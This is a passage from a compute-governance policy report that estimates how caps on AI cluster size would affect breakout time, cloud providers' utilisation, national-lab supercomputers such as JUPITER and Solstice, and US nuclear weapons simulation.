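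Isolated pods would need fewer changes. The limit of 128 accelerators allows one NVL72 rack but not two, so an operator using only whole racks would fall 56 accelerators short of it. A 144-GPU Kyber rack would exceed the limit. If Google's newest training chips still use cubes of 64, Google could build a pod from two cubes and leave the optical connections to other cubes switched off.

Smaller domains also leave more working chips idle when some fail. In an example from Shou and colleagues, a program needs groups of 16 GPUs, and two separate 32-GPU domains each lose one GPU. Each domain can then form only one full group, so 30 working GPUs sit idle. If the two domains were joined, only 14 would be idle.

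### Should the cap rise with the hardware?

The case for raising the cap is that a fixed one excludes much of the benefit of better hardware. Nvidia says its Rubin rack produces about ten times as many tokens per megawatt as its Blackwell predecessor, at about a tenth of the cost per token (Hsiao 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). These are the manufacturer's figures for one model and one kind of request. SemiAnalysis' early tests of another model found a fivefold gain per dollar, which is still large.

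Operators can get much of this gain without a rack. The PNY datasheet also shows that servers with eight Rubins produce ten times as many tokens per megawatt as servers with eight B200s. A cap of eight chips would therefore preserve much of the improvement, while a fixed cap on computing capacity would limit operators to one Rubin per cluster.

But a cap of eight chips would allow a much shorter breakout time with newer chips. Eight H100s would take four years to perform 10^24 FLOP, while eight Rubins would take less than six months (own arithmetic). Raising the cap to a whole rack would cut this to 18 days. It would also make a large violation easier to assemble, because a violator would need only about 160 Rubin racks to collect 100,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 6,250 clusters at the present cap.

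Larger domains can also make training more efficient. Shou and colleagues simulated training a model with 405 billion parameters, first with the most communication-intensive work confined to groups of eight GPUs and then with larger groups allowed. The larger groups made almost no difference on 1,024 GPUs, but they made training 1.45 times as fast on 16,384 GPUs and 3.4 times as fast on 131,072.

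The actual gains from linking more chips together depend on the software. Sul, Brown and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixture-of-Kittens* that training programs written for older networks often ran poorly on NVL72 racks. Their own program, designed for the racks, raised training speed by 41 percent on 512 GPUs.

Better algorithms are a reason to lower the cap over time, because they reduce the computation needed for a dangerous model. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change the size limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves it. *Keep the Future Human* would also let an international agency lower its limits on computation to compensate for better algorithms.

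The MIRI draft's limit would also become outdated more slowly, because the draft restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips. Under an agreement without that restriction, the parties would have to revise the limit much more often or accept growing side effects.

A fixed threshold of 16 H100-equivalents reduces efficiency very little if it only determines which clusters need monitoring, since the newest racks can still run in declared facilities. The burden falls instead on inspectors and small owners. In 2025, it took two full H100 servers to reach the threshold. With Rubin, a single board with two GPUs reaches it, so many more universities and small companies would have to register their machines.

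## How much capacity would cloud providers lose to smaller clusters?

Cloud providers rent the same chips to many customers in turn, so they need a new job for every chip that becomes free. Dividing a fleet into small clusters makes this harder in two ways. Some chips stay idle because no waiting job fits into the space left on a cluster, a problem called fragmentation. And if each cluster serves only its own customers, it needs its own reserve for busy periods. A provider that shares its clusters well would lose only a few percent of its capacity for jobs that still fit, but it could lose far more business from customers whose jobs no longer fit.

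### Stranded chips

If every job needs $g$ chips, a cluster of $c$ chips leaves a remainder idle:

$$\text{idle share} = \frac{c \bmod g}{c}$$

A 12-chip job on a 16-chip cluster leaves 4 chips unused, or 25 percent of the cluster. A single cluster of 1,024 chips could run 85 such jobs with 4 chips left over, but the same chips split into 64 clusters of 16 would leave 256 unused (own arithmetic).

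The provider can fill these gaps if other customers are waiting to run 4-chip jobs. Most jobs also come in sizes that leave no gap. *COMPASS-ABS* (Zhou and Wu, 2026) examined AI training records from two production clusters with eight-GPU servers. At most 0.44 percent of the job parts that had to stay within one server needed 3, 5, 6 or 7 GPUs. The rest needed 1, 2, 4 or 8, all of which divide evenly into 16.

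A job sometimes can't start even when enough GPUs are free, because they are on the wrong servers. In Zhou and Wu's example, three servers have 3, 5 and 2 free GPUs, but a job that needs 4 GPUs on each of two servers can't start. Providers already have this problem, called fragmentation. The cap would add to it mainly for jobs of 9 to 16 GPUs. A 16-H100 cluster consists of two ordinary eight-GPU servers, and these jobs would need space on both servers of the same cluster instead of any two servers.

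The cap allows only six of the newer B200s, so a 4-GPU job leaves two idle unless smaller jobs are waiting, and an 8-GPU job doesn't fit.

### Why separate pools need more spare chips

Suppose customers submit single-chip jobs independently of each other and keep $A$ chips busy on average. The number of busy chips then varies with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{A}$. A provider that wants to turn away few customers keeps a reserve of $k$ standard deviations:

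$$S = k\sqrt{A}$$

If the provider divides the same demand among $n$ separate pools, each has an average load of $A/n$, and the total reserve is

$$S_n = n \cdot k\sqrt{\frac{A}{n}} = \sqrt{n}\,S$$

Splitting one pool into 64 makes the total reserve eight times as large. If the total load averages 1,024 chips and $k = 2$, meaning a pool runs short about 2 percent of the time, one pool needs 64 spare chips and 64 pools need 512 in total (own arithmetic).

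Larger jobs increase the reserve further because demand rises and falls in bigger steps. If $\bar{g}$ is the average job size, weighted by chip time, the reserve becomes $k\sqrt{\bar{g}A}$.

Most of this loss disappears if the provider can send any job to any cluster. A single-chip job then has to wait only when every chip in every cluster is busy, as in one large cluster, so the reserve falls from 512 chips back to 64. An eight-chip job might still have to wait with 448 chips free, if they are spread seven to a cluster across 64 clusters. Better packing can reduce this fragmentation.

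*LooseLeaf* (2026) describes a system that shares GPUs by lending them to programmers only while their code is running, and uses the square-root rule to set its reserve. In a small experiment, the system's peak rose from 16 to 24 GPUs when the load tripled. Reserving one GPU for each session would have taken 24 GPUs before the increase and 72 after it.

In practice, providers can't run every job on every machine. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster of 155,410 GPUs shared by 81 departments of the Chinese company Alibaba. Over 99 percent of jobs specified a GPU model, so the fleet was already divided into separate pools by chip type.

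### How full are existing clusters?

The table lists recent figures, newest first. *ModelLess* (2026) measured how much GPU time could be freed if rarely used AI services gave up their GPUs after a minute without requests. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, analysed the public records of the Alibaba cluster. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) quotes an earlier analysis of Microsoft's clusters, and *Harvest* (2026) quotes an earlier analysis of a major cloud provider's inference cluster.

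| Source | Fleet | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ModelLess* | Rarely used AI services | GPU time the services could release | 47.8% |
| Zhang and Liao | Alibaba | GPU-hours requested, as a share of supply | 43.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Alibaba | GPUs allocated to jobs | 93% |
| Li and colleagues | Alibaba, online inference | Use of the GPU's computing units, median | 6% |
| *From Detection to Recovery* | Microsoft | GPU utilization, median | 52% |
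| *Harvest* | Major cloud provider, inference | GPU memory in use, mean | 43% |

The two figures for Alibaba's overall load, 43.4 and 93 percent, are hard to reconcile. Several of Li's co-authors work at Alibaba, so the 93 percent figure is probably the better guide to how many GPUs had a job. But a GPU with a job can still do very little work, and Zhang and Liao found that more than half of the recorded executions never became ready to compute. Losing a few more percent to fragmentation would add little to the capacity that clusters already waste.

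*Kant* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on scheduling software from the Chinese company ZTE, reports job sizes in clusters of tens of thousands of GPUs. Over 90 percent of jobs run on fewer than 8 GPUs, but they use less than 10 percent of GPU time. Jobs on 256 or more GPUs use over half of the time.

In Zhang and Liao's analysis, 78 percent of the Alibaba records are for one chip and 0.73 percent are for more than eight. These figures probably understate job sizes, because each record covers one machine and a large job can run on many. Li and colleagues counted whole jobs and found a median of 2 GPUs per job and a mean of 11.

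### How much can better packing recover?

The Alibaba study measured the share of idle GPUs that a new job could not use. The share was 5 percent for a job that needed one GPU and eight CPU cores. It rose to 28 percent for a job that needed eight GPUs and 128 CPU cores on the same server, mostly because other jobs had taken the CPU cores.

Li and colleagues also tested a restriction that resembles a limit on cluster size. They counted how many additional 128-GPU jobs the idle chips could support if each job could use chips anywhere in the fleet, and then if each job had to stay within a single network switch, which serves roughly 256 to 512 GPUs. The restriction reduced the number from 32 to 17 for Nvidia's H20 chips and from 8 to zero for A100s. Isolated pods would have a similar problem, because a 128-GPU job would need a completely empty pod.

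Schedulers can recover much of this capacity by filling partly used servers first. With ZTE's software, the share of partly used servers in an 8,000-GPU cluster fell from 8.5 percent to below 1 percent, and the share of GPUs allocated to jobs rose by 4.6 percent. The software can also confine small inference jobs to one zone and leave whole servers free elsewhere. A provider could use the same method to keep whole pods free.

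Moving running jobs also helps. In a replay of two months of Alibaba's records, software that packs running jobs together reduced the number of partly filled servers by 20.2 percent, even though 40 percent of tasks were too important to move. Zhou and Wu's scheduler also moves jobs, and each move paused a job for about eight seconds on their own cluster. The scheduler raised GPU use by 0.7 and 2 percent over the best alternative in simulations of the two production clusters, and by 16 percent in a test on real hardware.

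In one simulated 90-minute period, the other schedulers left 10 to 20 percent of GPUs idle. Over 90 percent of the blocked jobs needed more than 30 completely empty servers. Both limits on cluster size would ban such jobs, which would remove a major cause of today's fragmentation.

Under the 16-H100 cap, a provider could still move jobs between clusters, because copying the full memory of one H100 takes 26 seconds at 25 Gbit/s. Between isolated pods, the same copy would take more than a week (own arithmetic), so each pod would have to repack its own jobs.

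### Broken servers and spare chips

Large clusters also make it easier to replace failed hardware. Shou and colleagues monitored a cluster of about 3,000 GPUs for 160 days and found that an average of 3.83 percent of its eight-GPU servers were out of order. If failures are independent, a cluster of 1,000 such servers needs about 5 percent spares to cover nearly all failures (own arithmetic). The observed failures came in larger bursts than independence would predict, with more than 7.22 percent of servers out of order 1 percent of the time.

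A small cluster's spare servers count toward its size limit. At the average failure rate, 7.5 percent of 16-H100 clusters would have at least one broken server and could not run a 16-GPU job. Among pods of 16 servers, 46 percent would have at least one broken server and could not run a 128-GPU job. If an operator kept one server per pod as a spare and limited jobs to 120 GPUs, the pod could run them 88 percent of the time (all own arithmetic). Smaller jobs could continue on the working servers in clusters of either size.

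The size of a scale-up domain also affects how many GPUs go unused. Shou and colleagues used their failure records to simulate jobs that need groups of 32 linked chips. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks left 9.67 percent of GPUs unused, not counting broken ones, and Google's TPUv4 design left 10.30 percent. Their own InfinitePOD design, which can route around failures, left 0.44 percent. Most of the waste in Nvidia's racks occurs because two groups of 32 leave 8 of the 72 GPUs over. A cloud provider could often rent those eight to another customer.

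### Model copies and storage

Every cluster that serves a language model needs a complete copy of it. DeepSeek V4 Pro takes up 13 percent of the memory on 32 linked B200s, but 69 percent on the six that the cap allows (own arithmetic). The extra copies leave less room for users' conversations, which is one reason small clusters can cost more per token.

Spreading a model's users over too many copies is also expensive. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) tested Mixtral 8x7B, a small mixture-of-experts model, on two H100s. A million output tokens cost $0.87 at 25 requests per second but $15.25 at one request per second, because the GPUs cost the same however heavily they are used. A provider that divided 25 requests per second evenly among 25 pods would therefore pay the higher price in every pod. Sending all the requests to one pod, with a second copy as a backup, would avoid most of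 the increase.

Rarely used models waste GPUs even without a limit. *ModelLess* reports that 59 percent of the GPU time that services could release came in gaps of more than an hour, long enough to lend the GPU to another job. But the owner needed each GPU back about 99 times a day. Under the 16-H100 cap, a provider could load a 140 GB model from shared storage in 45 seconds (own arithmetic), but an isolated pod would have to store its own copies of the models.

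Disks for the library would cost little. A hundred models of 200 GB each take up 20 TB, which would cost $10,000 even at an assumed $500 per terabyte, compared with about $4 million for the pod's 128 H100s (own arithmetic). Customers' own data is harder to handle. A typical 10 GB software package would take 22 hours to reach a pod, so a customer with large files could not easily switch to another pod when the first was full.

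### An estimate for jobs that fit

Suppose a provider has 10,240 H100s, enough for 640 clusters of 16 or 80 pods of 128. Suppose also that jobs on one GPU use 30 percent of GPU time, jobs on two and on four GPUs use 10 percent each, jobs on eight use 35 percent, and jobs on 16 use 15 percent. The average job size, weighted by GPU time, is then 6.1 GPUs.

The estimate assumes that 4 percent of servers are broken and that the provider keeps a reserve of two standard deviations. Stranded chips make up 1 percent of the large cluster and 1 to 5 percent of the divided fleets, a range based on the gains ZTE reported from better packing. The cost per useful GPU-hour is the price of a GPU-hour divided by the share of GPUs in use. All results are this report's calculations.

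| Arrangement | Reserve | Total idle share | Cost per useful GPU-hour, relative to one large cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large cluster | 5% | 10% | 1.0 |
| 16-H100 cap, any job can go to any cluster | 5% | 10–14% | 1.0–1.05 |
| 16-H100 cap, no sharing | about 70% | about 75% | 3–4 |
| Isolated pods, any job can go to any pod | 5% | 10–14% | 1.0–1.05 |
| Isolated pods, no sharing | 35% | 40–44% | 1.5–1.6 |

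The formula is crude for separate 16-chip clusters, because a few large jobs can fill a whole cluster, but few providers would keep their clusters separate. The cap lets clusters exchange data at 25 Gbit/s, so the row with sharing is more realistic. This assumes that the clusters can stay in one building and that sharing a scheduler and storage doesn't make them a single cluster under the treaty.

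Isolated pods would probably fall between their two rows. A language-model request or a simulation with small input files could run on any pod that already stores the software. If half of the demand were this flexible and local jobs had priority, each pod would have about 58 GPUs busy with local work on average. Two standard deviations above that is 96, well below 128, so local customers would rarely have to wait, and flexible jobs could use the remaining GPUs (own arithmetic).

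Providers can also sell their reserve at a discount to customers who accept interruptions. At Alibaba, high-priority jobs alone occupied 68 percent of GPUs, and adding interruptible jobs raised the share to 93 percent. Because of the discount, providers earn less from the recovered hours than from ordinary ones.

### Savings on the network

The networks that smaller clusters need cost less. Shou and colleagues estimated the cost of the links within a scale-up domain from retail prices and assumed discounts, and used combined estimates for some parts.

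| Design | Chips in one domain | Network cost per chip | Cost per GB/s of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPUv4 | up to 4,096 | $1,567 | $5.22 |
| InfinitePOD | whole data centre | $2,627–3,741 | $3.28–4.68 |
| Nvidia NVL72 | 72 | $9,563 | $10.63 |
| Nvidia NVL576 | 576 | $30,418 | $33.80 |

A provider could save about $21,000 per chip by buying 72-GPU racks instead of a 576-GPU domain. Going from racks to eight-GPU servers saves less. In SemiAnalysis' May comparison, a GPU-hour cost $0.26 (about 12 percent) less in a server than in a rack. These savings would shrink if InfinitePOD works as its designers expect. Some of the designers work for Lightelligence, a photonics company, and InfinitePOD's optical component was still in testing when they published their estimates.

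Under the 16-H100 cap, H100 servers would keep their internal links, so the provider would save only on the network between servers. If that network makes up 10 percent of the cost of a GPU-hour and the provider saves half of that 10 percent, the 5 percent saving would cancel the largest loss in the table's row for the shared 16-H100 cap (own arithmetic). Providers that have already bought a fast network would save almost nothing.

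### Customers who can't split their jobs

Firms that train mid-sized models would be among the hardest hit. *From Detection to Recovery* describes training a language model on 504 GPUs, which is far below frontier scale. That job would have to be split across 32 clusters under the 16-H100 cap, or across four isolated pods. The largest generative AI job in Alibaba's records used over 2,000 GPUs and more than 800,000 GPU-hours. At the same efficiency per GPU, it would take at least 8.6 months in one pod or at least 5.7 years on 16 GPUs (own arithmetic).

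If Zeng and colleagues' job sizes are typical of clouds for AI training, more than half of the demand for GPU time would not fit into isolated pods. Under the 16-H100 cap, as little as about a tenth might still fit. A provider that had already bought its chips and found no other customers would have to spread the same costs over less work, so its cost per useful GPU-hour would at least double with isolated pods and could rise about tenfold under the cap (own arithmetic). Over time it would buy fewer chips or attract customers with smaller jobs.

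Those new customers might use the chips less intensively. On the Japanese cluster that *SAKURAONE* describes, large jobs kept their GPUs busy, while small jobs spent most of their time at low utilization. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) similarly found that GPUs on the supercomputer Perlmutter were busiest in jobs of 33 to 512 GPUs.

Clouds that mainly serve trained models would lose fewer customers. In one month of online inference with Alibaba's Qwen language models, models below 30 billion parameters used 60.9 percent of GPU-hours, and models above 100 billion used 4.1 percent. Li and colleagues explain that users prefer the smaller models because they cost less and work well enough after further training for a specific task. But demand for inference spread over several servers is growing. During the six months of the study, the number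 of GPUs in services that separate prefill from decode rose from 1,041 to 3,841. The larger of these services could not continue in their present form under the 16-H100 cap.

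## Could national laboratory supercomputers train frontier AI models?

Scientific supercomputers, like cloud providers' clusters, can have thousands of linked chips. Drafters could exempt them from a limit to protect climate research or lattice QCD, but the exemption would also cover training language models on them. One of these machines has already trained a model that the MIRI draft would ban, though any of those installed would need years to match the largest commercial training runs of 2026.

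An exemption would shorten breakout time mainly by letting a violator skip assembling a large cluster. Under the 16-H100 cap, a violator would first have to collect chips from many small clusters and connect them. An exempt supercomputer already has the chips, network, power supply and staff who know how to run it. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by requiring monitoring for every supercomputer.

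### The machines

The table compares public supercomputers with one commercial cluster. *Building JUPITER* (Herten, Badwaik and Bode, 2025) gives node counts and chip speeds for the first four machines. The figures for Alps and Isambard-AI come from their operators, and those for Lux come from OLCF. Equinox and Solstice are the two systems described in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025).

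Speeds are theoretical peaks for 16-bit arithmetic, in exaFLOP (10^18 operations) per second. The training times assume 40 percent utilisation (own arithmetic).

| Machine | Status | Accelerators | Peak 16-bit speed | Network per accelerator | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, US | installed | 63,744 | 53 | 267 Gbit/s | 13 hours | 54 days |
| El Capitan, US | installed | 44,544 | 44 | 200 Gbit/s | 16 hours | 66 days |
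| JUPITER, Germany | installed | 23,536 | 23 | 200 Gbit/s | 30 hours | 4 months |
| Frontier, US | installed | 38,416 | 15 | 200 Gbit/s | 2 days | 6.5 months |
| Alps, Switzerland | installed | 10,752 | 11 | 200 Gbit/s | 2.7 days | 9 months |
| Lux, US | installed | about 4,000 | 10 | 400 Gbit/s | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |
| Isambard-AI, UK | installed | 5,448 | 5 | 200 Gbit/s | 5.4 days | 18 months |
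| Equinox, US | due in 2026 | 10,000 | about 23 | not published | 31 hours | 4 months |
| Solstice, US | planned, no date | 100,000 | about 225 | not published | 3 hours | 13 days |
| Amazon's cluster for Anthropic | installed | about 500,000 | about 330 | not published | 2 hours | 9 days |

The value for Lux assumes that 16-bit arithmetic runs at half the 8-bit speed, and those for Equinox and Solstice assume B200 chips. Amazon announced its cluster, which spans several sites, in October 2025. By our calculation, the seven installed science machines together have about half the peak speed of Amazon's cluster.

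Most of the installed machines use Slingshot, a supercomputer network based on Ethernet, but JUPITER uses InfiniBand. Its network connects nodes in groups of 240, or 960 superchips, with full bandwidth within each group. Each group has sixteen 400 Gbit/s links to each of the other 26 groups. Together, these links can carry about 87 percent of what the group's superchips can send at once (own arithmetic). This is a capable network for AI training, although each chip has only half the network bandwidth of a chip in a typical H100 cluster.

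The fastest machine on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, has no accelerators. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes a Chinese system with 13.8 million CPU cores that reached 7.9 exaFLOP per second on a test of mixed-precision arithmetic. If it could train a model at half that speed, a 10^24 FLOP run would take about three days (own arithmetic). Nobody has published such a run, and CPUs may do much worse on real training than on this test. A limit that counts only accelerators would not cover this machine.

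### How long a run would take

The entry for JUPITER follows from the breakout formula with an assembly time of zero. Each of its GH200 superchips performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision:

$$\frac{10^{24}}{23{,}536 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} \approx 106{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 30\ \text{hours}$$

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or 123 days. If the developers used 8-bit arithmetic and still reached 40 percent of peak, both times would halve.

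The assumed 40 percent of peak speed is optimistic for some machines. The mixed-precision test suits accelerators well because it solves a large system of equations mostly by multiplying dense matrices. On this test, Frontier reached 77 percent of its 16-bit peak, El Capitan 38 percent and Aurora only 22 percent (own calculation from TOP500 results). Aurora would therefore probably need at least a day for 10^24 FLOP, rather than the 13 hours in the table.

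None of this matters much for a 10^24 limit. Even at 10 percent utilisation, JUPITER would reach it in five days.

The research institute Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025, which would take JUPITER 20 months. If the largest training runs have kept growing fourfold a year, as O'Gara and colleagues found for the last decade, they now use about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take JUPITER ten years. Solstice could match Grok 4's total in about two months and the larger total in 13 months. The 3 × 10^27 figure and all the training times are this report's own calculations.

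The danger of an exemption therefore depends on the training limit. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* propose a ban at 10^27 FLOP. JUPITER would need more than three years to break that ban, which would give other governments plenty of time to respond, while Solstice would need about four months. Every machine in the table could exceed the MIRI draft's limit within a week.

A violator could also start with the published weights of a model like Kimi K3, which would save most of the computation. The MIRI draft bans further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP, and JUPITER could do that much in three hours (own arithmetic). Further training is probably more worrying than training from scratch, because a supercomputer much too slow to train a frontier model from scratch could still improve one considerably.

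### What these machines have trained

The clearest example is Apertus, which the Swiss AI Initiative, led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, released in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens using up to 4,096 of Alps's superchips. Training a model of this type takes about six operations per parameter and token, so the total was

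$$6 \times 70 \times 10^{9} \times 15 \times 10^{12} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is six times the MIRI draft's limit. The run used about 6 million GPU-hours, which implies 30 percent of peak speed and about two months on 4,096 chips (own arithmetic). JUPITER could repeat the run in ten days at the same efficiency. Apertus was far from the frontier when it was released, but it shows that a public research centre can complete a run of this size on a shared scientific machine.

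In 2023, Dash and colleagues at Oak Ridge tested the training of GPT-style models on Frontier. They reached about 36 percent of peak speed with a 175-billion-parameter model and 32 percent with a trillion-parameter model. The trillion-parameter test used 3,072 processors (two per GPU card), about 4 percent of the machine. These were short performance tests, so they show that the software worked at that scale but not that Frontier could sustain such training for months.

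Argonne National Laboratory trained its AI weather model, AERIS, on 10,080 of Aurora's 10,624 nodes and sustained about 10.2 exaFLOP per second, roughly 20 percent of the 16-bit peak. At that speed, 10^24 FLOP would take 27 hours and 10^26 would take 113 days (own arithmetic). AERIS isn't a language model, but it is built from transformer layers and has a similar mix of matrix arithmetic and communication. Argonne's language-model project, AuroraGPT, has been smaller. An early model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so its training compute was less than a tenth of the MIRI limit.

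### The Genesis Mission

The US government now wants its scientific supercomputers to do much more of this work. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to lead the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research by combining AI with the national laboratories' supercomputers and data. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that the department chose the first 278 projects in July 2026, and that the White House put federal commitments at more than $5 billion. A consortium of over 340 members includes 157 companies and 142 universities.

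Lux, at Oak Ridge, is the programme's first supercomputer. It entered the TOP500 at number 14 in November 2026, according to Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*. Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, lists nuclear fusion and weather prediction among its uses. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD, and HPE to Deliver DOE's Newest AI Supercomputers* also names large-scale AI training as a purpose. Discovery, a larger system for both AI and simulation, should follow in 2028.

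Argonne's planned machines, Equinox and Solstice, are more explicitly for AI. The Department of Energy wants researchers to use them to train "new frontier models" for open science with Nvidia's Megatron software, which commercial developers also use. Los Alamos plans a system called Vision that will support foundation models and AI agents, according to the agency in charge of US nuclear weapons (NNSA, 2025). Its sister machine, Mission, is for weapons work. Both will use Nvidia's Rubin chips and InfiniBand. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) gives 2027 and 2028 for full deployment.

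These plans make it very hard to write an exemption based on purpose. "Scientific computing" at an American national laboratory now officially includes training large models, so an inspector would see nothing unusual in a training run on Solstice. The exemption would have to cover particular programs or jobs, and someone would have to check them.

### Obstacles to a prohibited run

Scientists share these machines, so a training run has to compete with their jobs. At Jülich, which operates JUPITER, reviewers from the research community decide who gets computing time. A four-month run on the whole machine would displace nearly every other project, so hundreds of research groups would notice.

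A run of 10^24 FLOP is much easier to fit in. It would take about 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 0.3% of what JUPITER can supply in a year. One of the machine's 960-superchip network groups could complete it in 30 days, leaving the other groups free (own arithmetic). Developers could also divide the run among many ordinary jobs, saving the model at the end of each job and continuing from it in the next. Very large jobs are not unusual enough to raise suspicion. The kilometre-scale ICON benchmark ran on 20,480 of JUPITER's superchips, and Herten and colleagues describe a quantum computer simulation that ran on 16,384.

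Peer review and queues could stop a research group from breaking an agreement without its government's knowledge. But both depend on the government that pays for the machine. If that government decided to break the agreement, it could order the centre to clear the queue.

Public records have a similar weakness. Many centres publish statistics about their jobs, and a sudden gap or a month of unusually large jobs would attract attention. But the operator keeps the records and could mislabel a job, and laboratories that do secret work publish much less. A large machine can also stay off the public lists entirely. LineShine first appeared on the TOP500 in June 2026, at number 1, and TOP500 (2026) notes that no other big Chinese system was reported in November.

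Old hardware is a handicap on some machines. Frontier's GPUs have about 39 percent of an H100's 16-bit speed and lack a faster 8-bit mode (own arithmetic from Herten and colleagues' figures). JUPITER, Alps and Isambard-AI use chips of the H100's generation, and Lux uses newer ones. Memory is not an obstacle, because training a trillion-parameter model takes very roughly 16 TB for the weights, gradients and optimiser data, and JUPITER's GPUs have about 2,300 TB in total (own arithmetic).

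The small number of accelerators per node is a more serious limitation. Most of these machines have only four, compared with 72 in a commercial rack, so training a mixture-of-experts model would send much more traffic over the slower network between nodes. Even a 1.45-fold slowdown, which Shou and colleagues simulated for a different kind of model, would add only hours to a 10^24 FLOP training run, but it would add weeks to a 10^26 FLOP run.

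Adapting software also takes time, especially for AMD and Intel chips, for which developers have written less training software. The results from Frontier and Aurora suggest that specialists can overcome this, with some loss of efficiency. The Jülich centre had a head start because it included Megatron training among the benchmarks it used to choose JUPITER's supplier. Laboratories can also do this work openly while they train permitted models for science, so a government's engineers might already have tested everything they needed by the time it decided to break an agreement.

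Commercial AI has outgrown these machines, which is the strongest reason to think they matter little. Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), a Russian article, cites an Epoch AI estimate that five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025. The other 29 percent includes Chinese companies and AI start-ups, so the laboratories' share must be much smaller. The November 2026 TOP500 list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links this to AI data centres' demand for new hardware.

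As long as no agreement is in force, a government that wanted to train a frontier model would therefore do better to use a commercial data centre. If an agreement split up or closely monitored commercial clusters but exempted science, the laboratories would have most of the large clusters that remained free of oversight. JUPITER alone has the computing capacity of about 1,470 clusters at the 16-H100 cap (own arithmetic), and the planned Solstice would have nearly ten times as much as JUPITER.

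## How would limits affect nuclear weapons simulation?

The United States built El Capitan to simulate nuclear weapons, but it could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in less than a day. Slower or smaller machines would make it harder to judge whether old warheads still work. Exempting weapons-simulation computers would leave some of the world's largest clusters at the sites least open to inspectors.

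### Stockpile stewardship

By its own count, the United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992. Since 1993 it has relied on stockpile stewardship, which combines computer simulation, laboratory experiments and surveillance, the regular examination of warheads taken from storage. Some of the experiments are subcritical, meaning they use nuclear material but never start a self-sustaining chain reaction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), the directors of the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) and the head of Strategic Command every year assess the stockpile for the president.

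The moratorium on testing is voluntary. In late 2025 President Trump suggested that the United States might test again, though it was unclear what would change. No US nuclear test appears to have followed. An underground explosion in Nevada in September 2026 used only chemical explosives, according to the NNSA (2026), the US nuclear weapons agency. Preparing a nuclear test would take 24 to 36 months.

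### What the simulations need

A weapons simulation calculates how explosives detonate, how materials flow and behave under extreme conditions, and how radiation moves through them. These processes affect each other, so the program has to calculate them together, often in three dimensions. Simulating them in the detail that scientists want takes a great deal of memory.

Many of the programs also use memory irregularly. A climate model can read its columns of air in a fixed order, but a weapons code often has to fetch data from scattered places in memory, and those data determine the next calculation. The processor then spends much of its time waiting for memory. In slides for the HPC User Forum (2021), Los Alamos described such problems as the worst match for existing computers and aimed to cut their solution time from months to days.

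The US National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) examines the computing that the weapons programme will need. Early simulations were calibrated to test data and could predict little outside the range of those tests. The National Academies attribute much of the improvement over the past three decades to weak scaling on ever larger machines. Even so, a "hero" calculation, one of the largest that scientists attempt, takes weeks to months on an exascale machine.

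El Capitan has a peak speed of 2.79 exaFLOP per second at the 64-bit precision common in science, about 22 times that of its predecessor, Sierra. Science & Technology Review's *Introducing El Capitan* (2024) explains that scientists can now run large sets of three-dimensional simulations, where they previously relied on one- or two-dimensional ones. They need the detail partly because ageing materials may not behave as expected.

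### Losses under the three limits

Los Alamos would lose much less than Livermore. Los Alamos's current weapons machine, Crossroads, uses CPUs, which none of the test limits covers. Livermore has spent years adapting its codes to GPUs. The chips in its El Capitan machine combine a CPU and a GPU, and would count as accelerators.

The table shows the estimated effect on El Capitan. The grid column is based on a fluid simulation that Livermore ran on 256 nodes (1,024 chips) with 13 billion calculation points. The last column assumes a hero calculation that takes one month on a tenth of the machine.

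| Limit | Chips per cluster | Peak 64-bit speed, petaFLOP/s | Grid spacing in the fluid simulation | Time for the hero calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-H100 cap | 10 | 0.6 | 4.7 times wider | 37 years |
| Isolated pods | 128 | 8 | 2 times wider | 3 years |
| Tenfold bandwidth cut | 44,544 | 2,790 | unchanged | 1.5 to 2.8 months |

All results are this report's own calculations. They assume 128 GB of memory per chip, the same number of points on each chip as before, and perfect scaling to smaller machines. For the bandwidth cut, they also assume that the program spends 5 to 20 percent of its time transferring data and doesn't compute during transfers. The laboratories don't publish that percentage for their weapons codes, so the last row is the least certain. The first two times are hypothetical, because a calculation that fills a tenth of El Capitan's memory would not fit in a pod.

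A pod would therefore need about as long for this calculation as the government would need to prepare an underground test. Under the 16-H100 cap, preparing a test would be far quicker than running the calculation. That would strengthen the argument for resuming testing. In 2024 the head of the NNSA said there were "no technical reasons" to test.

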